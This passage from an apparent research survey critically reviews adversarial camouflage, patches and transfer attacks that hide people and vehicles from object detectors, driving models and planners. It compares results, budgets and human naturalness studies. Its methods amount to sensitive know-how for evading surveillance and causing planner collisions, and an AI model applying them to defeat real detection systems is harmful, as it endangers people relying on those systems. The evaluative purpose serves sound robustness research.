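The abstract mentions various driving models, but Kong and colleagues report results only for Dolphins, and they acknowledge that the attack works mainly with white-box access. They did not test the texture on other vehicles or outside the simulator, so their claim of universality applies to instructions and tasks, not to a category of objects.

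### How failure shows

An attacker who measures the loss in the same renderer that produced the texture may see no sign of failure. Moving the texture to another renderer exposed FCA's weakness, and a printed copy is a harder test. Lou and colleagues put several textures on a model Audi Q5 at 1:24 scale and photographed it in three kinds of light. These are the average precision figures for YOLOv3, with the CARLA results for comparison:

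| Texture | CARLA | Normal light | Strong light | Low light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 52.5 | 91.3 | 90.9 | 91.7 |
| ACTIVE | 19.3 | 24.3 | 34.7 | 39.6 |
| Gradient calibration | 12.1 | 23.5 | 63.5 | 81.5 |
| RAUCA-E2E | 11.2 | 22.1 | 36.1 | 45.3 |
| R-PGA | 2.3 | 18.5 | 30.3 | 36.4 |

The gradient-calibration texture beat ACTIVE in CARLA and roughly matched it in normal light, but it lost most of its effect in low light. A faulty copy of the method probably does not explain the drop, because three of R-PGA's five authors also developed gradient calibration. The change of car may have contributed, if R-PGA reused the texture developed for the E-Tron without refitting it.

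R-PGA was the strongest attack in every light, but its lead was smaller than Lou and colleagues state. They report a lead of 6.1 points over RAUCA-E2E, which they treat as the best competitor, yet ACTIVE had a better average and was only 4.4 points behind R-PGA. The photographs were taken from 20 to 50 centimetres away, equivalent to about 5 to 12 metres for a full-sized car, and from angles of 30 and 60 degrees. The test therefore left out the level view, where Liang and colleagues had found attacks weakest.

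Texture points that no training view sampled keep their starting colours, leaving bare areas on the vehicle. A test that uses the same views misses these areas, so the average score can still be high. A tester who has both the starting and final textures can compare them to find the unchanged points, then aim cameras at those parts of the vehicle. DAS leaves part of the car bare by design, and Suryanto and colleagues attribute its poor results to this.

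Results at a single distance can also mislead. In Liang and colleagues' tests, average precision for ACTIVE rose from 14.6 at 5 metres to 37.0 at 15 metres. Part of this increase occurred because the detector had more trouble with very close cars, and average precision for the unaltered car also rose, from 60.4 to 84.3. As a percentage of the unaltered car's score, ACTIVE's score still rose from 24% to 44%. A texture's score therefore needs to be compared with that of an unaltered car at the same distance.

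A moving camera changes distance and angle together. Phute and colleagues filmed the E-Tron at clear noon along three paths and measured average precision on DETR:

| Texture | Flyover | Close orbit | Wide orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 89 | 94 | 100 |
| Random | 64 | 70 | 95 |
| CAMOU | 76 | 70 | 97 |
| FCA | 82 | 76 | 86 |
| RAUCA | 55 | 59 | 49 |
| Phute and colleagues' own | 78 | 76 | 95 |

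Only RAUCA beat the random texture on all three paths. Phute and colleagues optimised their own texture against DETR itself, and it scored zero in all nine weather conditions from the fixed raised camera, but it was no better than random colours once the camera moved. In their wider set of tests, they optimised the texture afresh for each set of conditions, but the attack still succeeded in only 20% of cases with the flyover, compared with 78% with the fixed raised camera.

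## Making the pattern look ordinary, and measuring whether it does

An attacker who works in public has to get past people as well as models. In papers on such attacks, "subtle" or "stealthy" can mean that a change is too small to see, or that it is in plain view but raises no suspicion, like the print on a shirt. Naturalness applies only to visible patterns, and means how far people judge them to be an ordinary part of the scene.

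### Why one distance can't rank both

Adversarial noise is usually limited to changing each colour value by at most 10 on a scale of 0 to 255, or about 4% of the range. Camouflage on an object usually has no such limit. Repainting a black car white changes many values by more than 200, yet the car still looks ordinary.

The L2 norm ranks them no better. Take three changes to one picture:

- faint noise that moves every value by 10;
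- a garish sticker that covers 1% of the picture and moves each value there by 100;
- a plain coat of paint that covers 25% of the picture and also moves each value by 100.

The L2 distance is proportional to the size of the change times the square root of the share of the picture it covers. That gives 10 for the noise, 100 × √0.01 = 10 for the sticker and 100 × √0.25 = 50 for the paint. By this measure the sticker is as subtle as the noise and the paint is five times as conspicuous, but the sticker is the most likely to make a passer-by stop.

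Adversarial noise also has to be stronger to work after it is printed and photographed. In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Duan, Ma and colleagues (2020) printed noise made with projected gradient descent at budgets of 16, 32, 64 and 128, then photographed the prints. The noise made a classifier mistake a wood texture for a street sign only at a budget of 128, which is half the full range of pixel values. On a sports jersey, it failed even at 128. An attacker outdoors therefore has little choice but to use a visible pattern.

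Looking ordinary is also different from being hard to spot. A tartan jacket looks ordinary on a city street but is easy to see. Woodland camouflage is hard to see among trees, but it draws attention in a supermarket. Some of the methods below aim for an ordinary-looking print and others try to match the background, so a test of one property doesn't measure the other.

In a Norwegian naval study, a generative network produced overlays that made a classifier mistake frigates for civilian ships. This result applies only to the classifier. A sailor might find the overlay odd, or might find it ordinary and still recognise a warship by its outline.

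### Staying close to a chosen picture

Huang and colleagues' UPC attack uses what they call a semantic constraint. After every update Δδ, the program pulls the pattern δ back towards a natural picture I:

δ ← Proj∞(δ + Δδ, I, ε).

Proj∞ limits each colour value to the range from I − ε to I + ε. If a pixel of the natural picture has the value 120 and ε is 30, a pattern value that an update raises to 170 is reduced to 150. Projected gradient descent uses the same operation but centres the range on the photograph under attack. UPC centres it on a picture that the attacker would be willing to wear, so the pattern can differ from a plain shirt by any amount.

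Huang and colleagues kept the constraint when they tested UPC's other components, so their results do not measure how much it alone weakens the attack. Limiting how much each pixel can change also does little to control texture. If each pixel in a picture of a dog changes randomly by up to 30, the dog is still recognizable, but the picture is heavily grainy.

Guesmi, Bilasco and colleagues (2023), in *AdvART*, replaced the hard limit with a penalty. Their program changes the pixels of a patch to minimise

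αL_det + βL_sim² + γL_tv,

where L_det is the detector's highest score for a person, L_sim measures the difference from a chosen artwork, and L_tv is total variation. The weights are 1, 8 and 0.5. For L_sim they tried the mean squared difference between the pixels and the negative of the cosine similarity.

The second choice does not work as printed. Cosine similarity between two ordinary pictures lies between 0 and 1, and squaring L_sim removes its minus sign, so minimising L_sim² would push the patch away from the artwork. The program presumably used a different formula, because the finished patch closely resembled the artwork. Cosine similarity also ignores overall brightness, so a copy at half the brightness still scores 1.

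The constraint weakens the attack more with some artworks than with others. The main patch lowered the YOLOv4-tiny detector's average precision for people to 8.8, on a scale where the detector's own results on clean pictures count as 100. Patches based on four other artworks lowered it to between 9.9 and 15.1.

### Borrowing a style

Duan and colleagues' method, AdvCam, doesn't tie the pattern to the pixels of a particular picture. The attacker marks a region of a photograph and supplies a second picture, of stains for example, whose style the region should take on. The program then changes the pixels in that region to minimise

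L_style + L_content + L_smooth + λL_adv.

The style loss uses a separate network that turns each picture into feature maps, which record how strongly features such as a colour or an edge appear at each position. For every pair of features, the program multiplies their strengths at each position and adds up the products. Suppose "brown" has strengths 1, 0 and 2 at three positions and "rough" has 0, 1 and 2. The sum is 0 + 0 + 4 = 4, and shuffling the positions does not change it. The table of all these sums, the Gram matrix, therefore records which features occur together but not where. The style loss is the difference between the Gram matrices of the two pictures.

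The content loss compares deeper features position by position, so that a stained sign still looks like a sign. The smoothness loss is a form of total variation. For printed patterns, the program also applies random rotations, sizes, colour shifts and backgrounds, and minimises the adversarial loss for the worst of these variations instead of the average.

Raising the weight λ favors a successful attack over a natural look. Duan and colleagues start λ at 1,000 and raise it by 1,000 at a time until the attack succeeds or λ reaches 10,000. On 2,000 ImageNet pictures, a larger λ raised the success rate by up to 20% for a region of fixed size. Enlarging the region from 40 by 40 to 120 by 120 pixels raised it by up to 40% for a fixed λ. An attacker can therefore gain more by covering a larger area than by accepting a less natural pattern.

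AdvCam computes a new pattern for each photograph, so its results don't show whether one pattern would work across a whole category of objects. It also attacks classifiers, and its tests used two separately trained VGG-19 networks, one as the surrogate and the other as the victim.

### Searching inside an image generator

The GAP and NAG attacks train a generator's weights. *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors* (2021), whose method later papers call NAP, instead freezes a generative adversarial network that has already learned to draw realistic pictures. The attacker searches for the input, a list of numbers called a latent vector, whose output best hides a person from the detector. Every candidate patch is therefore something the network can draw, such as a dog.

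When Guesmi and colleagues ran NAP from different starting vectors, some runs produced unrealistic patches that did not resemble anything recognizable. The attack also became weaker when they trained it with random changes in size, angle and lighting. They attribute this to the small range of pictures the frozen network can produce, which leaves few candidates that fool the detector under all those changes.

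A diffusion model offers a wider range. It starts from random noise and removes the noise step by step until a picture remains, guided by a text prompt. Yan, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Diff-NAT*, argue that earlier attacks with such models search too narrowly because they keep the prompt fixed, for example at "a dog". Diff-NAT optimises two things:

1. It begins with the prompt "A high quality image of a dog" and turns the last word into a list of adjustable numbers. Gradient steps on these numbers can carry the picture from a dog towards another kind of thing.
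2. It then keeps the word fixed and adjusts the initial noise, which changes the particular picture within that kind.

The program alternates between 15 rounds on the word and 200 on the noise, for 630 rounds in all. It limits the noise values to between −0.2 and 0.2 to keep the result realistic. Applying this limit to the noise values themselves would alter about 84% of the values in ordinary starting noise, so it presumably applies to the change from the starting values.

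Yan and colleagues report that their patch lowers YOLOv2's average precision for people to 4.4, compared with 9.7 for the best earlier natural-looking patch. The wider search therefore recovered some of the strength that patches usually lose when they are made to look natural, though the comparison does not show how much is still lost.

*VFACamou* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a diffusion model to make clothing meant to evade drone cameras. The attacker chooses a prompt for the texture, such as "trunk", and the program renders the texture on a moving 3D body. Two losses control the texture's appearance. One pulls its colours towards reference sets such as jungle green or desert yellow, and lets each part match a different colour. The other keeps local contrast near a target value, because military patterns tend to have moderate contrast at several scales.

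The clothing evaded Faster R-CNN in 93% of digital tests, compared with 43% for the best competing method. We don't know how much the appearance losses weaken the attack, because VFACamou removed them only to measure the effect on colour, not on attack strength. Without a training step that varies the size of the person, the success rate was 59%, a far larger effect than any difference in looks is likely to have had.

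### Repainting vehicles in photographs

*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* starts from photographs of real vehicles. The attacker trains ControlNet, an add-on that feeds extra guidance into a diffusion model, to repaint the vehicle without changing the background. As with GAP, the attacker optimises the weights of a network, and the paint differs from one picture to the next.

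The method has two strategies. The image-level strategy copies the look of a narrow band around the vehicle, so a car would need new paint whenever it moved. The scene-level strategy copies an object that is common in that kind of scene, such as a tree for a road. To test whether scene-level paint works in new places, the researchers took two vehicles per type of scene, each with its own paint, and placed each one into five new backgrounds. The paint still worked, with an average precision of 38.2, compared with 99.5 for the same vehicles in their original colours.

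Training has two stages. The first trains the network to restyle a vehicle while preserving the lightness of its surface, which carries most of the visible shape. The second adds a loss that pushes the detector to label the vehicle as background. When the researchers combined the stages, training became unstable. Early on, the network often failed to draw a vehicle. The detector then found none, so the loss fell without any real attack.

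Restyling lowers detection even without an attack on the detector. The next table gives average precision for everyday photographs from the COCO collection and for aerial photographs of New Zealand. ViTDet is a detector built on a vision transformer. The first number in each pair is for the image-level strategy and the second for the scene-level strategy:

| Photographs and detector | Unaltered | Restyled only | Restyled to fool the detector |
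|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, Faster R-CNN | 85.6 | 67.2 / 65.1 | 15.0 / 16.6 |
| COCO, ViTDet | 91.4 | 73.6 / 72.1 | 19.2 / 12.5 |
| Aerial, Faster R-CNN | 98.3 | 92.4 / 77.2 | 18.3 / 27.5 |
| Aerial, ViTDet | 97.8 | 85.2 / 52.9 | 13.7 / 11.1 |

(The last column uses the paper's main results, because its table on restyling appears to swap these figures between the two collections.)

In the last row, painting cars to resemble part of the scene accounts for about half of the total fall under the scene-level strategy. A vehicle that blends in is harder for both detectors and people to find. Matching the pattern to the background therefore makes it look more ordinary and also strengthens the attack to some extent.

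These edits are only images, and nobody could apply them to a real car as they stand. The method works from a single view and does not model the vehicle's shape or materials, so it gives no colours for the side facing away from the camera.

### Moving the cells of a fixed palette

*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) restricts the attacker more severely. The attacker fixes the colours in advance and can only move the seed points of a Voronoi diagram, which divides a surface into cells, each containing the points nearest to one seed. With one colour per cell, the result looks like the angular "splinter" camouflage that some armies use.

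Giving each pixel the colour of its nearest seed would cause abrupt jumps like those in ordinary rendering, so the method mixes the colours instead. For a pixel at distance dᵢ from seed i, which has colour cᵢ,

wᵢ = exp(−dᵢ/τ) / Σₖ exp(−dₖ/τ), and colour = Σᵢ wᵢcᵢ.

With τ = 0.001, a pixel whose two nearest seeds are 0.100 and 0.102 away takes 88% of its colour from the nearer one. If the distances are 0.100 and 0.110, it takes practically all of its colour from the nearer one. Only the edges of the cells blur, and the gradient passes through those edges.

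Each pattern has 256 seeds with two coordinates each, so the attacker controls 512 numbers. A freely painted patch of the same size, 256 by 256 pixels, has 196,608 adjustable numbers. The researchers optimised the patterns against the detector YOLOv10b and compared each one with unoptimised Voronoi patterns in the same colours. This control separates the effect of the seeds' positions from the effect of wearing camouflage.

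The optimised pattern had little effect when pasted as a patch onto people in COCO photographs. Average precision, measured from 0 to 1 and averaged over stricter overlap requirements, was 0.45 with the control patterns and 0.39 to 0.42 with the optimised ones. As full clothing on computer-generated people, the optimised pattern lowered average precision from 0.59–0.70 to 0.26–0.29. The two tests use different pictures and training, but the larger covered area probably explains much of the difference. The paper's tests include no freely painted pattern, so they don't measure how much the restriction weakens the attack.

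The positions and colours of the cells work only together. When the researchers repainted the optimised cells in another palette, the patterns did no better than the controls. Changing a single colour could raise the detector's average precision by about 0.17. A dye that prints too light could therefore undo much of the attack, though nobody has yet printed these patterns to test them.

### Asking people

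A researcher can show people one picture at a time and ask whether it looks natural, ask them to rate it on a scale, or ask them to choose between several. The studies of these attacks differ so much in their questions that their percentages are not comparable:

| Study | Participants | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues | 130 | Judge single photographs as natural or not | AdvCam 80.7%, per-image noise 77.3%, unconstrained patch 19.0% |
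| Guesmi and colleagues | 20 | Score patches from 0 to 100% | AdvART 94.5%, NAP 47.8%, UPC 18.2%, patch of Thys and colleagues 15.0% |
| Yan and colleagues (Diff-NAT) | 45 | Pick the four most natural patches | Best Diff-NAT patch 75.6% |
| *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack* | Not stated | Pick the vehicle that best matches a reference area | 53.1% image-level, 85.3% scene-level |

Duan and colleagues' study is the only one of the four that compares a visible pattern with small per-image noise. The noise had a budget of 16, larger than the usual 10, and covered only the main object. People called the noisy pictures natural 77.3% of the time and the AdvCam pictures 80.7% of the time. The reported uncertainty of 1.5 points for each figure matches the standard error expected from 1,953 answers. The difference of 3.4 points has a standard error of about 2.2, so it is too small to show that either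 kind of picture looks more natural. The study also shows that a visible change with no size limit can look as natural as strictly limited noise.

The 80.7% is hard to interpret because the study did not include unaltered photographs for comparison. If people would call 82% of those natural, AdvCam's pictures look almost as natural as the originals. If they would call 98% natural, the attack makes about one picture in six look unnatural. The researchers also removed failed attacks before the test, so the score covers only successful ones.

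People may also notice the noise and still call the picture natural, because they take it for grain from the camera. A test of visibility would show them the original and the altered picture side by side and ask which was altered. They would probably do better at that task than at judging single pictures, so 77.3% is not evidence that noise with a budget of 16 is invisible.

UPC's constraint was meant to make its pattern look natural, but people gave the pattern a score of 18.2%, only three points above a patch with no limit on its content. The test had 20 participants and apparently one pattern per method, so the scores may reflect the choice of picture. A shirt with a well-known style of artwork on it will look more normal than one with a distorted animal, whichever method produced them. Participants also gave a single score for both how natural the pattern was and whether it lacked conspicuous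 features.

Votes among patches measure only relative naturalness. In the Diff-NAT study, each person cast four votes, for a total of 180 across 16 patches, so choosing at random would give each patch about 11. The paper reports that all six Diff-NAT patches placed in the top nine. One of them received 34 votes, but the other eight patches in the top nine received between 12 and 17 each, and three of those eight patches came from competing methods. Apart from the one clear favorite, the Diff-NAT patches were about as natural as the best competing ones.

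The wording of the question can also favour a method. In the image-editing study, the question was which vehicle best matched the reference area, and the method's style loss trains it to match that area. The competing methods could take only a square sample of it. Even so, the method roughly tied with one of them, Diff-PGD, on the aerial photographs with the image-level strategy.

A second test in the same paper asked which vehicle looked most natural in the scene. The full method received 71.4% of the votes for aerial photographs and 94.6% for COCO, compared with 33% expected by chance. It was compared only with versions of itself that lacked one of its losses or its two-stage training. The paper explains that other methods also differ in how well they preserve the vehicle's shape, which can affect how realistic people find the style. For this problem it cites *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing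 Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks* (2023), a study of human judgements by Li, Zhang and colleagues. The second test is therefore a fairer test of the losses, but it doesn't rank the method against other attacks.

All these participants knew that their task was to judge pictures. A guard or a driver glances at a scene while doing something else, and may miss a pattern that looks odd in a survey. But a guard also sees the pattern in motion and from several distances, and may have more reason to be suspicious. For this reason, the Voronoi paper does not claim physical stealth, and calls for controlled, ethics-approved studies. It still concludes, without reporting a test, that a human observer cannot tell its patterns from ordinary Voronoi patterns. Even if that is true, the patterns look like camouflage, which is less ordinary on a commuter than on a soldier.

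### Scores that stand in for people

Researchers often use a computed score because it takes little effort and gives repeatable results. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and local structure in two pictures and gives 1 for identical ones. Guesmi and colleagues report 0.95 between their best patch and the artwork. The image-editing paper instead uses SSIM to check that a repainted vehicle has kept its shape. Its COCO vehicles scored 0.85 with Faster R-CNN as the target, compared with 0.68 for AdvCam.

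Neither use of SSIM measures naturalness directly. A patch can closely copy a painting and still look absurd on a raincoat, and a car can keep its shape while turning bright pink. SSIM would also penalise an ordinary new print for differing from the old one. The score depends on the reference picture, so someone has to judge separately whether that picture suits the scene.

VFACamou's evidence is a colour similarity score, which was 75.3% with the two appearance losses and 64.2% without them. The score combines the distance between colours with the overlap of their histograms, which count how often each colour occurs but not where. Shuffling the pixels of a forest photograph would make the forest unrecognisable without changing the histogram. A colour score cannot support the abstract's claim that the clothing reduces human detection rates.

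A trained detector could also stand in for human observers. The Voronoi paper cites Van der Burg and colleagues (2025), who found that networks such as YOLO can approximate how well people find camouflaged targets, although the match was poorer at close range. Detectors may therefore be useful for judging ordinary camouflage. But an adversarial pattern is built to make a detector fail where a person would not, so a detector's failure to find the object would not show that the pattern looks ordinary to people.

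Any score becomes less reliable once an attacker trains to improve it. In the second stage of the image-editing method, the vehicles' colours drifted away from the reference while the style loss stayed almost the same. The optimisation had found changes that helped fool the detector but barely affected the style loss. The researchers had to add a loss that compares the colours with those from the first stage. A tester should therefore give little weight to a naturalness score that also appears, in some form, in the training loss, and should instead ask people how natural the pattern looks.

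### Whether a natural look always costs strength

Natural-looking patterns are a subset of all patterns, so the best natural-looking pattern can't beat the best pattern overall on the same model, pictures and covered area. Yan and colleagues base their case for Diff-NAT on this argument. It is correct, but it doesn't show how much effectiveness is lost by requiring a natural look. It also assumes that the attacker finds the best pattern in each set, while gradient methods usually stop at a good one.

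Guesmi and colleagues' comparison of average precision gives the clearest figures:

| Detector | Thys and colleagues (no limit on content) | NAP | AdvART | UPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 2.1 | 12.1 | 20.8 | 48.6 |
| YOLOv3 | 22.5 | 34.9 | 15.8 | 54.4 |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 8.7 | 10.0 | 34.9 | 63.8 |
| YOLOv4 | 12.9 | 22.6 | 17.7 | 64.2 |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 3.3 | 8.7 | 8.8 | 57.9 |
| Mean | 9.9 | 17.7 | 19.6 | 57.8 |
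| Naturalness score | 15.0% | 47.8% | 94.5% | 18.2% |

The unconstrained patch was stronger than NAP on all five detectors and stronger than AdvART on all but YOLOv3, so natural-looking patches were usually weaker here, by about eight to ten points on average. But patches did not get steadily weaker as they looked more natural. People rated AdvART almost twice as natural as NAP, and its mean was only two points weaker. UPC was nearly the least natural and by far the weakest, perhaps because Huang and colleagues designed it for Faster R-CNN.

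The training conditions differed too. Guesmi and colleagues note that the NAP figures come from a patch trained and tested without random transformations, while AdvART was trained with them. This may explain why AdvART did better on a printed T-shirt, where it hid its single wearer from YOLOv4-tiny 72% of the time and NAP 55%, although the two had tied in the digital test.

Some changes improved both appearance and attack strength. Replacing the mean squared difference with cosine similarity raised AdvART's SSIM from 0.88 to 0.95 and lowered average precision from 14 to 8.8. In the image-editing work, moving from version 1.5 of the diffusion model Stable Diffusion to version 3.5 raised SSIM slightly in all four tests. It strengthened the attack in the two tests on aerial photographs but weakened it in the two on COCO, where average precision on ViTDet rose from 12.5 to 29.7.

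Area can matter more than appearance. Doubling AdvART's relative patch size from 0.1 to 0.2 lowered average precision from 55.7 to 8.8, far more than the average gap between AdvART and the unconstrained patch. AdvCam's results with larger regions are consistent with this. When Duan and colleagues prepared pictures for their survey, AdvCam succeeded on 122 of 150 and the unconstrained patch on only 101, but the patch had to fit in a circle inside the object while AdvCam could use the whole object region. A natural pattern that covers a whole garment may therefore beat a conspicuous one that covers only the chest, but that is little evidence of how much looking natural weakens an attack.

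Naturalness thus does not always reduce strength in the attacks researchers build, although some reduction is common when the area stays the same. A direct measurement would keep the detector, the area and the training pictures fixed, vary only the weight of the appearance loss, and have people rate the pattern at each setting. Duan and colleagues came close when they varied λ from 1,000 to 10,000, but their survey participants saw each picture only at the lowest setting that fooled the classifier.

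## Testing whether a pattern fools models it was not trained on

Most of the success rates so far come from white-box tests. An attacker who faces an unknown camera system has to make the pattern on a surrogate model and rely on transfer. To measure transfer, a tester freezes the finished pattern, or the weights of the generator, and tests it on models that were not used to make it. The result depends heavily on which models the tester picks.

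### Two transfer tables

Poursaeed and colleagues trained shared patterns on ImageNet classifiers and tested each one on three networks. These are the fooling rates for an L2 budget of 2,000:

| Pattern trained on | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 93.9% | 89.6% | 52.2% |
| VGG-19 | 88.0% | 94.9% | 49.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 31.9% | 30.6% | 79.5% |
| VGG-16 and VGG-19 | 90.5% | 90.1% | 54.1% |

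VGG-16 and VGG-19 are 16-layer and 19-layer versions of the same design. If VGG-19 were the only unseen model tested, the VGG-16 pattern would lose four points, compared with 42 points if the unseen model were ResNet-152.

Transfer also depends on the direction. The VGG-16 pattern fooled ResNet-152 on 52.2% of pictures, but the ResNet-152 pattern fooled VGG-16 on only 31.9%. The ResNet-152 pattern was weaker even on its own model, and it kept a smaller share of its fooling rate when transferred (40%, against 56% for the VGG-16 pattern). A better-trained pattern might have done better, since the 2017 algorithm beat GAP on ResNet-152 at this budget. Random noise of the same size also changes some labels, so part of the 31.9% may not be due to training.

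For the last row, the generator minimised a weighted sum of the fooling losses for both VGG networks. Poursaeed and colleagues conclude that joint training improves transfer, but their only evidence is the 54.1% fooling rate on ResNet-152, 1.9 points higher than the VGG-16 pattern achieved. The other two figures in the row do not measure transfer, because both VGG networks were used in training. On those networks, the joint pattern was 3.4 and 4.8 points weaker than the patterns trained on each network alone. Adding a second surrogate that closely resembles the first evidently helps little.

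These rates are not comparable with transfer rates at the usual L-infinity budget of 10. A 224-by-224-pixel image has 150,528 colour values, so noise that changes every value by 10 has an L2 norm of about 3,880. An L2 budget of 2,000 allows a change of about 5 per value if spread evenly, but the attacker may concentrate it in one place.

Huang and colleagues ran a similar test on detectors with their camouflage for people, UPC. They made one pattern on a Faster R-CNN built on VGG-16 and another on one built on ResNet-101, and put each on eight regions of a virtual walking figure. The numbers are detection rates, so a low number means a successful attack:

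| Detector | No pattern | Pattern from VGG-16 | Pattern from ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, VGG-16 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.06 |
| Faster R-CNN, VGG-16, less training data | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101, less training data | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-152 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.43 |
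| Faster R-CNN, MobileNet | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| R-FCN, ResNet-101 | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| SSD, VGG-16 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| YOLOv2 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| YOLOv3 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| RetinaNet | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.49 |

The VGG-16 pattern nearly hides the figure from its own detector, but the ResNet-101 version still detects it in 78% of pictures. The ResNet-101 pattern transfers much better, with the VGG-16 version detecting the figure in only 10%. Across the ten detectors that neither pattern was made on, the average detection rate is 53% for the VGG-16 pattern and 38% for the ResNet-101 pattern. In the classifier table, however, the VGG patterns transferred better than the ResNet one. Neither family is therefore a better surrogate in general, so a tester has to try several.

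Similarity in architecture also predicts transfer poorly here. The ResNet-101 pattern barely affected the ResNet-50 detector (0.78), although it worked well on the less closely related MobileNet (0.25) and YOLOv2 (0.38). Training data matters too. Two versions of Faster R-CNN use the same ResNet-101 design, but when the figure wore the VGG-16 pattern, the version trained on fewer pictures missed it far more often.

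Huang and colleagues describe this as good transfer because detection fell on every model. But the transfer test has no control with ordinary pictures in place of the pattern. Such pictures had almost no effect on the two source detectors, but their effect on the other ten is unknown. Any busy print covering the body may have caused some of YOLOv3's fall from 1.00 to 0.69. SSD's 0.13 is weaker evidence of transfer than it looks, because SSD is also built on VGG-16 and missed a quarter of the figures even when they had no pattern.

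### Comparing a shared pattern fairly with per-image noise

Per-image noise can transfer too. A fair test of whether a generator or shared pattern transfers better uses the same surrogate, budget, pictures and target models for both attacks. It also runs the per-image attack for enough steps to reach its full strength, and includes training time in the generator's total computation. A difference in any of these can change which attack appears better.

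In the classifier table, the fooling rate depends heavily on the surrogate. The same method had a fooling rate of 89.6% on VGG-19 when trained on VGG-16, but 30.6% when trained on ResNet-152. A weak method trained on VGG-16 could therefore easily beat a strong one trained on ResNet-152.

A small difference in budget is also enough to change which attack wins. GAP's shared pattern narrowly beat its picture-dependent noise on VGG-16 when both had a budget of 10. If the picture-dependent noise had a budget of 13 and the shared pattern stayed at 10, the picture-dependent noise would win by about five points.

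The choice of target models can also reverse the ranking. *NAT* (Nakka and Alahi, 2025) tested two earlier generators, LTP and BIA, on 41 ImageNet models, with VGG-16 as the surrogate for both. LTP had the higher average fooling rate on the 16 convolutional networks (71.5% against 64.8%), but BIA had the higher rate on seven vision transformers (18.9% against 15.5%).

A comparison from self-driving research differs in several conditions at once. Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026), in *Off the Rails*, attacked planners that score a fixed list of possible paths and drive the one with the highest score. One attack computed noise for each camera frame, with a budget of 8. The other used a single patch for all scenes, pasted onto nearby vehicles. Both had white-box access to the planner. These are the shares of scenes with a collision that was the planner's fault:

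| Planner | No attack → noise for each frame | No attack → random patch → trained patch |
|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.0% → 38.4% | 1.3% → 2.2% → 13.6% |
| GTRS-DP | 11.3% → 50.7% | 9.3% → 9.2% → 10.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 9.5% → 45.0% | 2.6% → 2.6% → 9.1% |
| GTRS-Dense | 7.9% → 25.8% | 0.7% → 0.7% → 2.9% |

Bouzidi and colleagues attribute the patch's weaker results to the difficulty of working in every scene. That probably contributes, but the patch also covers only part of the picture and has no limit on how far it may change a pixel. The pictures in the two tests differ too, since GTRS-Dense without an attack collided in 7.9% of scenes in one and 0.7% in the other. The table therefore doesn't show how much weaker an attack becomes when it uses the same pattern in every scene.

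The random-colour patch serves as a control. By the paper's attack success rate, it succeeded in 42% to 55% of cases in this test, close to the trained patch's 51% to 69%, so that rate is weak evidence that an attack works. The two patches' collision results differed widely on DiffusionDrive but were almost the same on GTRS-DP.

Training time matters most when the test is small. Suppose a generator takes 24 hours to train and then 0.01 seconds per picture, while a per-image attack takes 2 seconds per picture. The generator takes less total time only after about 43,000 pictures. For a test on 1,000 pictures, the per-image attack takes about 33 minutes and the generator more than a day. If a paper reports only the time per picture after training, the generator appears 200 times as fast for both test sizes.

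### Generators against longer per-image attacks

The case for generators is strongest for targeted transfer, where an unseen model must output the label the attacker chose. Noise made for a single picture can exploit details of the surrogate's decision boundary near that picture, and those details differ between models. A generator has to find features that work on thousands of pictures, and such features are more likely to matter to other models. Naseer and colleagues' 2021 targeted generators, which match perturbed pictures to real pictures of the target class, reached a target accuracy of 32.6% when transferring from a VGG-19 surrogate to a WideResNet, which they report is 16 times the rate of a per-image attack.

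Zhao, Liu and Larson replied later in 2021, in *On Success and Simplicity*, that researchers had been stopping per-image attacks too early. An attack can reach the target label on the surrogate within a few steps, but its transfer to other models keeps improving for hundreds of steps. They also replaced the usual cross-entropy loss with one that raises the target label's raw score. With both changes, per-image attacks gave better results than the generators, and they needed no trained generator or extra pictures.

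The choice of loss matters because the gradient of cross-entropy almost vanishes once the surrogate gives the target label a probability near 1, even though another model may still give it a low probability. The relativistic loss addresses the same weakness in generators. If the loss uses the target's raw score instead, the gradient with respect to that score stays the same however confident the surrogate becomes.

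The direction of the gradient differs too. Cross-entropy also lowers the scores of other labels, mainly those to which the surrogate still assigns high probability, and these labels may be different for another model. The difference in direction remains even in attacks that discard the gradient's size and use only its sign.

The dispute is about digital noise made for individual images, which is no use on a jacket or a car. But the lesson about the loss also applies to shared patterns, since Zhao and colleagues used the same loss to make targeted universal perturbations without any training images.

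### One generator for each neuron

Later generators often attack a surrogate's internal features instead of its final labels, because different models may share more of those features. LTP and BIA both train a generator to push an altered picture's features at one middle layer of VGG-16 away from those of the original. Nakka and Alahi noticed that these generators put nearly the same circular texture on every picture.

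They examined the layer's 512 channels to find out why. Each channel, which they call a neuron, maps where one feature appears in the picture. LTP's noise changed one neuron strongly and a handful moderately, but left 424 (83%) largely unaffected. They synthesised a picture for each of the eight most disturbed neurons that activates it as strongly as possible. All eight showed similar circular textures, which resembled the noise. Their explanation is that the generator increases its loss most easily by disturbing one concept, so the attack transfers only to models that depend on that concept.

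NAT trains a separate generator for each neuron. For neuron j, the generator maximises

‖fʲ(x) − fʲ(x′)‖²,

where x is the original picture, x′ the altered one, and fʲ the map for that neuron alone. Changing other neurons earns no reward, so the generator for a stripe neuron has to disturb stripes. Training proceeds in stages:

1. Train all 512 generators briefly, on about 3% of the ImageNet training pictures.
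2. Rank them by how often they fool a separate model, DenseNet-121.
3. Train the best 40 on the whole training set.

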